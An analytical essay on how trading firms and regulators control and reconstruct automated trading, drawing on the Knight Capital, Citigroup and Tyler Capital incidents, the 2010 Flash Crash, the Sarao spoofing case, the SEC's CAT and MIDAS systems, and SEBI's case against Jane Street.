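The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for clients or for themselves. Their controls must stop orders that would take a client or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so it can't rely on a client to set its own limits. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

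The RTS 6 chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, since otherwise it could only cancel all of them. Before orders go out, the firm must limit their price, value and volume, and the number of messages it sends. It must count all orders towards those limits as soon as it sends them. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated person turns it back on.

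Under RTS 6, a firm can override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated individual must authorise it. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, and their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the event. The people who receive the alerts must respond "in a timely manner" but have no fixed deadline, which is understandable because a legislator can't say in advance how long a person should take to understand a new problem.

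### Knight Capital and the forgotten code

Knight Capital had been subject to the market access rule for about a year when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The router was designed to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the router's eight servers so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. A technician did not install the code on one of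 the servers, and nobody checked the work.

The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with the setting at "yes", seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short sales of about $3.15 billion, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

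Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The error may also have meant little to anyone who did open one, because the firm had retired the Power Peg function nine years earlier.

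The delay after 9:30 is harder to excuse. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, in an account that held trades the firm could not match to customers' orders. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their main monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, produced no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

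These details help explain why Knight responded slowly. Its staff noticed the problem early but did not understand it, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. They could have stopped the losses without understanding Power Peg if the firm had had a rule such as "if an unexplained position passes $50 million, disconnect first and investigate afterwards", and someone with the authority to apply it.

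An automatic limit would have worked much faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so they would have passed the limit in roughly a second.

In 2011, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls against the new rule and found them adequate. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. This failure of judgment is more troubling than the confusion on the morning the router failed, because the people responsible had months to think.

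Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings. When the SEC wrote that a simple double-check could have averted the loss, it already knew which server to check. But anyone who asked beforehand what would stop the router if it went wrong could have seen that the limits were not linked to the orders.

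### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup had many more automatic controls than Knight when a London trader made a typing error on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened next almost minute by minute.

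The trader checked the size, but a price feed was unavailable, so the software substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. The trader did not look at other fields on the screen, which showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, but most were soft blocks, which the trader could and did dismiss together with one click. The soft block on the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, reported that the total could not be found. A final confirmation box then showed a value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

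| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold, across 283 orders | | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value, but the rest was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The trading algorithm further limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the day. An index of European shares still fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

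The system raised alerts quickly enough, generating 284 within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. Staff could see that they all came from one trader. But the desk that normally watched for such alerts was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. The covering staff saw the market fall and called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup's own order. They learned of the bank's involvement from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the order.

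A second team monitored trading, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error mostly by luck. At 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's side of the trade, the trader saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the order took several attempts, the last of which succeeded at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the algorithm began selling.

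The main gap, according to the FCA, was the lack of a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in May 2013, which stood at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The hard block on each share order was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

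#### What Citigroup's own overseers had found

Internal auditors had warned about part of this in August 2020. They reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including those in the system that the trader later used, and that this could lead to erroneous orders and disrupt the market. Compliance staff made a similar finding about the share trading desks that October. At least some of Citigroup's overseers had kept their judgment, since they understood the weakness and put it in writing about a year and a half before the incident.

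But the PRA also found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed a limit on the size of their quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Thirty-one of the changes were increases. Each year the business had to justify its limits to second-line risk managers, who were supposed to challenge its reasons. An outside review found that there was not always evidence that they had done so, and that the 2021 exercise had missed a wrongly documented limit.

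An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 showed how a firm can lose a control without realising it. Four months earlier, engineers had switched off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug disabled several other controls as well, including the one for duplicate orders. In May, the order router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. Citigroup's monitors did not notice because the disabled control produced no alerts. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and staff cancelled the parent order by 14:45, after the router had generated more than a million smaller ones. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow a trade through all of them, which made faults like this harder to find.

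The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million after discounts for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had raised over the four years. That is progress, but it provides little protection if adding the missing hard block isn't treated as a high priority.

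### Tyler Capital and the severed cables

The third firm, Tyler Capital, stopped an algorithm that was working properly. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm in London to its trading system near Chicago. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. The trading system sat in the exchange's data centre and could keep trading without the cables, but staff in London lost their fast connection for monitoring it.

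Min and Borch reconstructed the response from interviews and internal documents. The firm received an automatic alert about the loss, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with the firm's engineers, the network provider and the exchange to find the cause. He also began watching the market through a manual tool that the exchange supplied, but it was slightly slower than the usual connection. He decided that this was not good enough and activated the kill switch about 30 minutes after the firm had learned of the problem.

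This is good evidence that someone at the firm had kept his judgment. The firm had not lost money or breached a limit, so no automatic rule would have stopped the system. He had to weigh the profits the firm would give up against the risk of a fault that staff might see too late. He also had the authority to stop the whole system without first persuading the people who built it. Min and Borch write that trading firms routinely use the kill switch when their losses are excessive, but they treat it as unusual that Tyler Capital was willing to use it after losing only its monitoring.

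The firm was also careful about restarting. When the connection returned after about twelve hours, staff checked the system and reconciled every order. They kept a backup network running for another twelve hours and reviewed how well they had handled the incident.

Even so, 30 minutes is a long time in an automated market. If Tyler Capital's system had been losing money at Knight's average rate, it would have lost about $307 million before anyone pressed the switch. Min and Borch reasonably point out that the firm would probably have responded much faster to a critical failure. The firm also spent part of the half hour finding out what had happened, which was sensible while the algorithm was behaving normally. But it could not be sure that this would continue, and by its own reasoning the slower tool did not give enough protection. It might have done better to stop the algorithm first and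 find the cause afterwards.

### Risk that builds up between daily reports

Banks have traditionally relied on end-of-day reports to keep risk within limits. The Senior Supervisors Group warned in its April 2015 note that a desk could build up a large position during the day, before those reports were run. For example, a desk with a $50 million limit might reach $400 million at 11 a.m. and return to zero by 4 p.m. The evening report would show no breach, even though the bank had risked a serious loss for much of the day. If the algorithm had failed at noon, the bank might also have had to carry the position overnight.

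The supervisors wanted independent risk managers to see these exposures during the day, and senior managers to understand how quickly a position could grow.

The supervisors wanted risk managers to have the power to delay or decline an activity. This power is very useful before an algorithm's launch, or when a desk asks for a higher limit. It is less useful in an emergency if the risk manager has to brief someone before acting, since a one-hour briefing would have outlasted the whole Knight incident. The supervisors' wording, "pending senior management briefing and consideration", can also mean that trading stops in the meantime. This arrangement is better because waiting too long to halt trading can destroy the firm, whereas an unnecessary halt usually loses only some profit.

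The note sets out principles and questions for banks and their supervisors, so it does not show how many risk managers had this power. But nearly three years after Knight's collapse, the supervisors considered stronger controls an "immediate need".

### Whether judgment has moved to the setting of limits

Many people in the industry would say that the important judgment now happens before trading, when someone chooses the limits. The CFTC made this point about controls moving upstream, and the incidents largely support it. At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders before anyone monitoring the trading could have read an alert. At Knight, a working limit would have stopped the trading in a second, while senior staff failed to stop it in 45 minutes.

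Setting a limit takes judgment, even though the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a firm is willing to lose $10 million to a faulty algorithm. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions, so a firm that expected the same loss rate would cap the algorithm's position at about $145 million. Citigroup lost about 3.4 percent of what it sold, which would allow a cap of about $290 million. At Knight's average pace, the lower cap would have stopped the orders after about one minute and the higher one after about two. Someone who knows the market has to decide which loss rate is more realistic, and how much higher it could be on a bank holiday, when few people are trading.

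A limit can also be too low, which blocks legitimate trades and gives traders a reason to ask for exceptions. Citigroup was probably right to relax its price control in March 2020, but it should not have left the new figure in place for two years.

Even a well-chosen limit catches only some errors. A $4 billion cap on baskets would have stopped the $444 billion order, but if the trader had typed one zero too many and entered $580 million, the order would have passed. Catching that kind of mistake requires a lower soft block and a person who takes the warning seriously, which is much easier with one warning than with 711. RTS 6 requires the risk function to verify an override, which makes sense because a second person is less likely to share the first one's mistake.

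If judgment has moved to setting limits, some firms have exercised it badly. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, criticised firms for unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and unreasonable credit limits for institutional clients. In *Market Access*, it described firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, and some that were unsure what their own thresholds were. FINRA also expects firms to make sure that temporary changes to limits are reversed, which did not happen at Citigroup. Because FINRA inspects brokers routinely, these findings are not confined to firms that have had a famous accident, though it does not say how many firms were involved.

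Human judgment during trading still matters, because a limit protects only against the kinds of failure someone foresaw. Tyler Capital's cables broke in a way that its network provider had specifically tried to prevent. When Citigroup's duplicate-order control failed silently, a person at the exchange or its monitoring system had to notice the odd behaviour from outside. Automatic limits work best in the first seconds of a failure. After that, people have minutes, which is enough if they know who is allowed to stop the algorithm and don't have to identify the cause first.

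### When many firms stop at once

Automatic stops can make a market less stable even when each firm has good reasons to use them. A common type is the stop-loss order, which sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. Suppose three firms own the same share, which trades at $100, and have set stop-losses at $97, $95 and $93. Each firm's sale pushes the price down by $2. If bad news takes the price to $97, the first firm sells and the price falls to $95. This triggers the second firm's sale and then the third's, which takes the price to $91. The stop-losses have added $6 to the $3 fall caused by the news.

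Stopping an algorithm can also do harm even if the shutdown itself involves no selling. Many algorithms continuously offer to buy and sell, and when their owners switch them off at the same time, anyone who still needs to sell finds few buyers. Min and Borch argue that this happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, when many firms paused trading because their data looked unreliable. The SEC and the CFTC doubted that such pauses had played a dominant role.

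This objection is a good one, but it applies to some controls more than others. A hard block on an erroneous order protects both the firm and the market. If Citigroup had blocked its whole basket, nobody in Europe would have been worse off. The danger comes from rules that make a firm sell or withdraw because of what the market is doing, especially when many firms use similar rules. A risk manager who sets a stop-loss can't see where other firms have set theirs, much as the quantitative funds of August 2007 couldn't see one another's holdings. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading, but a firm that tests this alone can't know what would happen if twenty others shut down in the same minute.

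Min and Borch suggest stronger duties for market makers, the firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell in return for benefits from an exchange. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement in 2021 required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. An exchange in Amsterdam also excused its market makers during extreme volatility, when other traders need them most. Min and Borch accept that a firm must still be able to use its kill switch when its own systems fail.

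In the first few minutes, it is hard for a firm to tell a fault in its own trading from a market problem. Citigroup's monitors thought the market was causing a problem that came from their own bank's order. A firm with a strict duty to keep trading might therefore leave a broken algorithm running because it blames the market. It would be safer to let a firm stop whenever it can't explain or monitor its own orders, and to remove the exemption for volatility alone.

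Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone when prices move too fast. A pause does not work if trading continues on another exchange, but if it covers the linked markets, no firm has to sell while the others withdraw. A pause also gives staff time to check whether they caused the problem. At Citigroup, the trader took about three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order after seeing the wrong position on the screen.

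## How well regulators can reconstruct and question automated trading

The trader at Citigroup could see the bad order on a single screen, but a regulator who wants to explain a sudden market-wide fall has to collect orders from many exchanges and firms, put them in sequence, and work out who sent them and why. After the Flash Crash of 2010, American regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation and almost five years to charge a trader with contributing to it. They now have much better data on share trading, but order data rarely show what a trader intended.

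### What a reconstruction requires

| Task | Data needed | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect the orders | Every order, change, cancellation and trade at each venue | Data engineers, and lawyers who can demand records |
| Put them in sequence | Time stamps, and the error of each clock | People who know how trading systems record events |
| Find out who sent them | Codes linking each order to a client, a firm and ideally an algorithm | Analysts who know how brokers route orders |
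| Estimate their effect | Unfilled orders at every price, and prices in linked markets | Economists and statisticians |
| Infer intent | Messages, program code, test records and testimony | Investigators, and people who have traded |

Differences between firms' clocks can make trading records show events in the wrong order. In November 2026 the SEC proposed that firms keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Within that limit, one firm's clock could run 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow. If the first firm recorded a cancellation that happened at 40 milliseconds past ten o'clock, and the second recorded a trade that happened at 50, the records would show the cancellation at 90 milliseconds past ten and the trade at exactly ten, reversing their order.

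A signal travelling at the speed of light takes less than 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago, where the main stock-index futures trade, to Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey. Algorithms can therefore react to one another many times within the permitted clock error of 50 milliseconds. European rules allow high-frequency firms an error of only 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times tighter.

Tracing orders to their source is difficult because brokers split them. When Citigroup's order router malfunctioned in May 2021, it turned one parent order into more than a million smaller ones. An analyst who couldn't link the smaller orders would mistake the malfunction for a million separate trading decisions.

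Intent is the hardest thing to reconstruct. Spoofers cancel most of their orders, but so do honest market makers, because they change their prices whenever the market moves. An analyst can check whether a trader cancels large orders whenever they are about to trade, and whether the same trader profits from small orders on the other side. But the best evidence is often an email or a request to a programmer, which no exchange collects.

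### The official account of the Flash Crash

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published a first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), twelve days after the crash. They called reconstructing even a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking". Trading took place in microseconds, but the process for collecting data was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

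The SEC analyzed data on more than 19 billion shares and each exchange's best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). A 6.5-hour trading day has 23.4 million milliseconds, so this could mean up to 183 billion pairs of prices for each exchange.

About 250 firms had handled futures trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m. CFTC staff concentrated on the accounts with the ten largest long and ten largest short positions. One of these accounts had only sold. It traded from about 2:32 to 2:51 p.m. and accounted for an average of 9 percent of the volume in that time. The staff found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. They listed several hypotheses but did not settle on a cause, which was sensible after twelve days.

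The final report came out on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It attributed the crash to nervous markets and the large sell order from Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company. The company's algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms trade very quickly and hold positions briefly, bought some of the futures and then began selling them, often to one another.

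This trading raised volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyers want to keep them. High-frequency traders accounted for over 33 percent of volume at one stage, but together rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

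The futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because firms had withdrawn from trading. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

In June 2010, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, more than three months before the final report gave a full explanation of the fall. Regulators had already seen enough to know that a pause would have helped, whatever the cause.

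### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed replied that its trades made up only about 1 percent of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. This is consistent with the regulators' figure of 9 percent, which covered only the minutes when the company was selling. A better argument for the company is that it and others had made hedging trades of similar size before without causing a crash. But one earlier sale of this size took more than five hours, while this one took about twenty minutes.

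CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, argued that its market had stayed orderly. At the worst point, the price range for futures was as little as a fifth of that for a share-market fund tracking the same index. CME had an interest in this conclusion. Its figures suggest that the futures market was more resilient, but the selling could still have started there and spread.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined orders as well as completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and broadly supported the official explanation. It also compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when the futures exchange handled a record number of messages. Conditions were similarly tense and message rates were comparable, but no such crash occurred, so heavy message traffic alone is a poor explanation.

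They then built a simulation in which a large sell order, under similar conditions, could cause a flash crash. This shows that the official account is possible, but they acknowledged that a different mechanism could produce the same price path.

The most interesting finding is that prices started to recover almost immediately after the system began labelling late trades as delayed. As the crash began, some trades in the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 index started to reach the public record late, and the labelling began when the delay reached 90 seconds. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once the labels showed which prices were old. Or the rapid trading may have caused the delays. The five-second pause in futures happened at almost the same moment, so timing alone can't show which event brought buyers back.

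To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know which data each firm's algorithms used and why they stopped trading. Aldrich and colleagues did not have access to the algorithms. Regulators can demand this information, but few firms would remember months later why a program had paused unless they had logged the reason.

Min and Borch treat the crash as an accident of the whole system, in which many firms' algorithms respond to one another. This view helps explain why the search for a single culprit has been so inconclusive, but it doesn't help much in explaining why the market crashed on 6 May and not on other days when traders were nervous.

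### The spoofing charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London, of spoofing that had contributed to the crash. His software placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. If the best available price was 1,100, for example, he might have hundreds of contracts for sale at 1,101. Other traders would see these orders and lower their own prices, and he could profit from genuine trades.

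Regulators first focused on the largest positions, which was a poor way to find this behaviour because a cancelled order does not create a position. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the official reports' summaries of unfilled orders did not accurately show the imbalances that prosecutors later attributed to Sarao.

The exchange had noticed him, though, and on the day of the crash it reminded him that he must enter orders in good faith. The CFTC later received a detailed tip from an outside trader who had found the pattern in market data. The evidence was available to a skilled person years before the charges, so the market's complexity doesn't fully explain the long delay.

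Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020. The plea established that he had tried to deceive other traders, but it did not settle whether he caused the crash. An economist working for the government had found that large imbalances in unfilled orders significantly affected later prices. Aldrich and colleagues found almost no effect from orders as far from the current price as Sarao's. They also argued that nobody could have foreseen a crash from his trading.

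Their argument that Sarao did not cause the crash is stronger, particularly since he had used the same technique on many other days. But they conceded that some algorithms might have watched for such imbalances and withdrawn, and that nobody can rule this out afterwards. Investigators were much better at showing what Sarao intended than how he affected the market, partly because they had emails in which he asked programmers for the features he wanted.

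### The tools that regulators built

In 2013 the SEC began using a system called MIDAS, which collects the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders. It gathers about a billion records a day, each time-stamped to the microsecond. Tradeworx, a firm with its own high-frequency trading business, supplied the technology for about $2.5 million a year. Analysts can use it to examine orders and cancellations across the stock market without requesting files from every exchange, but the feeds do not identify the traders.

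The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was meant to fill that gap. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the commission adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012 and approved the plan to build it in November 2016. CAT collects orders for US shares and options and links them to customers, so an analyst can follow an order from the customer through the brokers to the exchange.

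The SEC used CAT to study the surge in the shares of GameStop, a video-game retailer, in January 2021. Staff found that the number of accounts trading the shares rose from fewer than 10,000 a day to nearly 900,000, and they estimated how much of the buying came from short sellers closing their positions. This analysis would have been much harder at the time of the Flash Crash in 2010. But the SEC published it nearly nine months after the event, longer than its staff and the CFTC's had taken to explain the Flash Crash.

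#### Who pays for the audit trail

CAT costs much more than MIDAS, with a 2025 budget of roughly $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to fund CAT. The court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share of the cost to brokers, and had left actual costs out of its economic analysis. It did not rule that CAT itself was unlawful.

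The company that runs the system, CAT LLC, then warned that it might be unable to continue without workable funding. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary arrangement that lets CAT LLC bill brokers until 31 March 2028. The SEC acknowledged that both it and the exchanges rely on CAT to oversee the market. In August, CAT LLC asked to recover costs from the final stage of building the system (*Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions of the National Market System Plan*, 2026), so the parties were still arguing about past costs as well as future ones.

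The SEC has also reduced what CAT must do. In September 2025 it relaxed the requirement to link the stages of each order by the next day, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*. In March 2026 it allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old and introduced a spending cap. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports expected savings of $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus up to about $24 million more.

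Most investigations use recent data, so deleting old records may save money with little harm to enforcement. But an investigation like the one into Sarao could lose its most important evidence, because authorities charged him nearly five years after the crash. The SEC could reduce this risk by keeping complete records for days with unusual price movements, although it would sometimes choose the wrong days.

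In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget, and exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data as they do now, but directly to the SEC or a body it chose. Legis1 reports that large trading firms and several exchanges had supported government funding, and that the deadline for comments is 25 January 2027. Direct SEC control would make it easier to see who is responsible for costs and errors, but relying on Congress for funding would expose the system to budget cuts.

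Neither tool would have been enough to reconstruct the Flash Crash, because both cover securities and the crash began in futures, which the CFTC oversees. Sarao also traded futures. Investigators of a similar event would still have to combine records from two agencies' markets, which use different customer codes and formats.

### Germany's rule on tagging algorithms

In 2013, Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading that required firms to tag their orders with a code for the algorithm involved, so that investigators could separate one program's orders from the rest of the firm's activity. The European Union later introduced its own version.

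Nathan Coombs, who found that some small German firms did not understand algorithms built by others, studied this law through 15 individual and group interviews with people including compliance officers, IT staff and regulators. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports that firms commonly interpreted the tagging rule creatively and so applied it differently from one another. Algorithms could also change faster than firms notified the authorities of the changes.

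It is hard to decide what counts as one algorithm. Suppose a firm has one program that predicts prices, another that decides how much to buy and a third that splits the order. It could give all three a single tag or use a different tag for every combination. If it changes the prediction model every night, it could issue a new tag each morning or keep the same one for years. A regulator who doesn't know these choices could easily conclude from two firms' tags that one has many more algorithms than the other.

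Some of Coombs's interviewees nevertheless thought the law had had a "professionalising impact" on firms that traded at high speed with their own money. A tagging rule can give compliance officers more authority, because developers can't send orders with a valid tag until someone has recorded what the program is. Even if the tags are inconsistent, the rule gives them a legal reason to ask for an explanation.

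The study shows that a regulator can receive a code with every order and still need to talk to the firm to learn what the code means. It is too small to measure how much authority compliance officers gained, and it doesn't show whether German regulators became better at finding misconduct.

### SEBI's case against Jane Street

Intent was harder to establish when the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) investigated Jane Street, an American trading firm. In an order issued in July 2025, before it had heard the firm's defence, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and making unlawful gains of about ₹48.43 billion (more than $560 million).

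According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures heavily on certain mornings, which raised the index. It also took much larger positions in options that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, the index fell, and the options became more valuable.

Suppose a firm buys ₹100 crore of shares, pushes the index up by 1 percent and loses ₹1 crore when it sells them. If its options gain as much from a fall as a ₹100 crore bet against the index would, it earns about ₹1 crore on them and breaks even. If the options are equivalent to a ₹700 crore bet, it earns about ₹7 crore on them and makes a net profit of about ₹6 crore. The relative size of the two positions is therefore important evidence. SEBI calculated that on 17 January 2024 the options position was about seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. It put the day's options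 profit at about ₹735 crore and the loss on the other trades at about ₹62 crore.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as arbitrage, profiting from a price difference between related markets. If options imply a higher value for the index than the shares do, a firm can buy the shares and take the opposite position in options. These trades could look much like the ones SEBI described. The unequal positions are evidence against simple arbitrage, in which the two sides would roughly match, but a firm can have an honest reason to leave part of a position unhedged.

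Order records could help decide between the two accounts. If the price gap existed before Jane Street bought the shares, and its purchases shrank as the gap closed, arbitrage would look more plausible. If the firm kept buying after the gap had closed, SEBI's account would look more plausible. Someone would also have to estimate how far the index would have moved without Jane Street, which no record can show directly.

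The two sides have spent much of the appeal arguing about such records. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the firm asked for order logs with times, prices, quantities and the identities of the other traders. SEBI replied that it had already supplied the material it relied on, and that the other traders were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd" and argued that the firm should explain its trading instead.

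SEBI has a good point about the identities, but times and prices are central to the defence, because a firm can't properly test a claim about its effect on the index if it sees only its own orders. Jane Street also told the appeals tribunal that earlier surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If that description is fair, analysts with access to the trading data reached opposite conclusions.

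On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the records. SEBI had told the tribunal that the case was still under investigation, so the main allegation remained undecided more than fifteen months after the order. SEBI had lifted its temporary trading ban after Jane Street placed the disputed amount in escrow.

The work on Jane Street may have made SEBI quicker to recognise similar patterns. In September 2026 it acted against two related Indian entities that it said had distorted prices with futures trades to profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The second case shows that SEBI can find the pattern again, but a tribunal has yet to test whether SEBI interpreted it correctly.

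### Whether regulators have enough people

A few experts can make a large difference. Gregg Berman, a physicist who had worked at RiskMetrics, led much of the SEC's work on the Flash Crash and later ran the office that used MIDAS. Agencies can hire such people or buy technology from trading firms, as the SEC did with MIDAS, but they need enough permanent staff to judge what suppliers give them.

Both main American market regulators have recently shrunk. The SEC's staff fell from about 5,000 to about 4,200 between the autumn of 2024 and the middle of 2025. The CFTC's inspector general reported that the agency's full-time staff fell by more than a fifth in a year, from about 700 to about 560 in the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the CFTC was dealing with rapid growth in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events.

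These totals don't show how many of the people who left could reconstruct an order book. An agency could lose that ability when five analysts resign, even if losing a hundred other staff would not affect it. A more useful audit would give the remaining analysts the records of an old incident and measure how long they take to find the cause.

According to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, European supervisors also lack the resources to fully scrutinise firms' algorithmic trading, so RTS 6 relies heavily on the firms' own managers and control staff. Firms must assess themselves every year, but many practitioners told the EU's markets authority that a lack of guidance had made the resulting reports varied and of doubtful use to regulators. But regulators sometimes intervene before a disaster. In one British case, a firm changed an algorithm and its controls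 after the FCA's surveillance staff raised concerns.

### When regulators understood but acted slowly

The gap between when officials first identified a problem and when they acted helps distinguish delay from a lack of understanding. SEBI began looking into Jane Street in 2024, after news reports that the firm had sued former employees in New York, accusing them of taking a valuable Indian options strategy. The National Stock Exchange sent Jane Street a warning in February 2025, and SEBI issued its order in July. Officials needed some of that time to analyze complex trades. But they had a specific concern by February at the latest, and they spent part of the remaining months deciding how strong the evidence had to be before they intervened.

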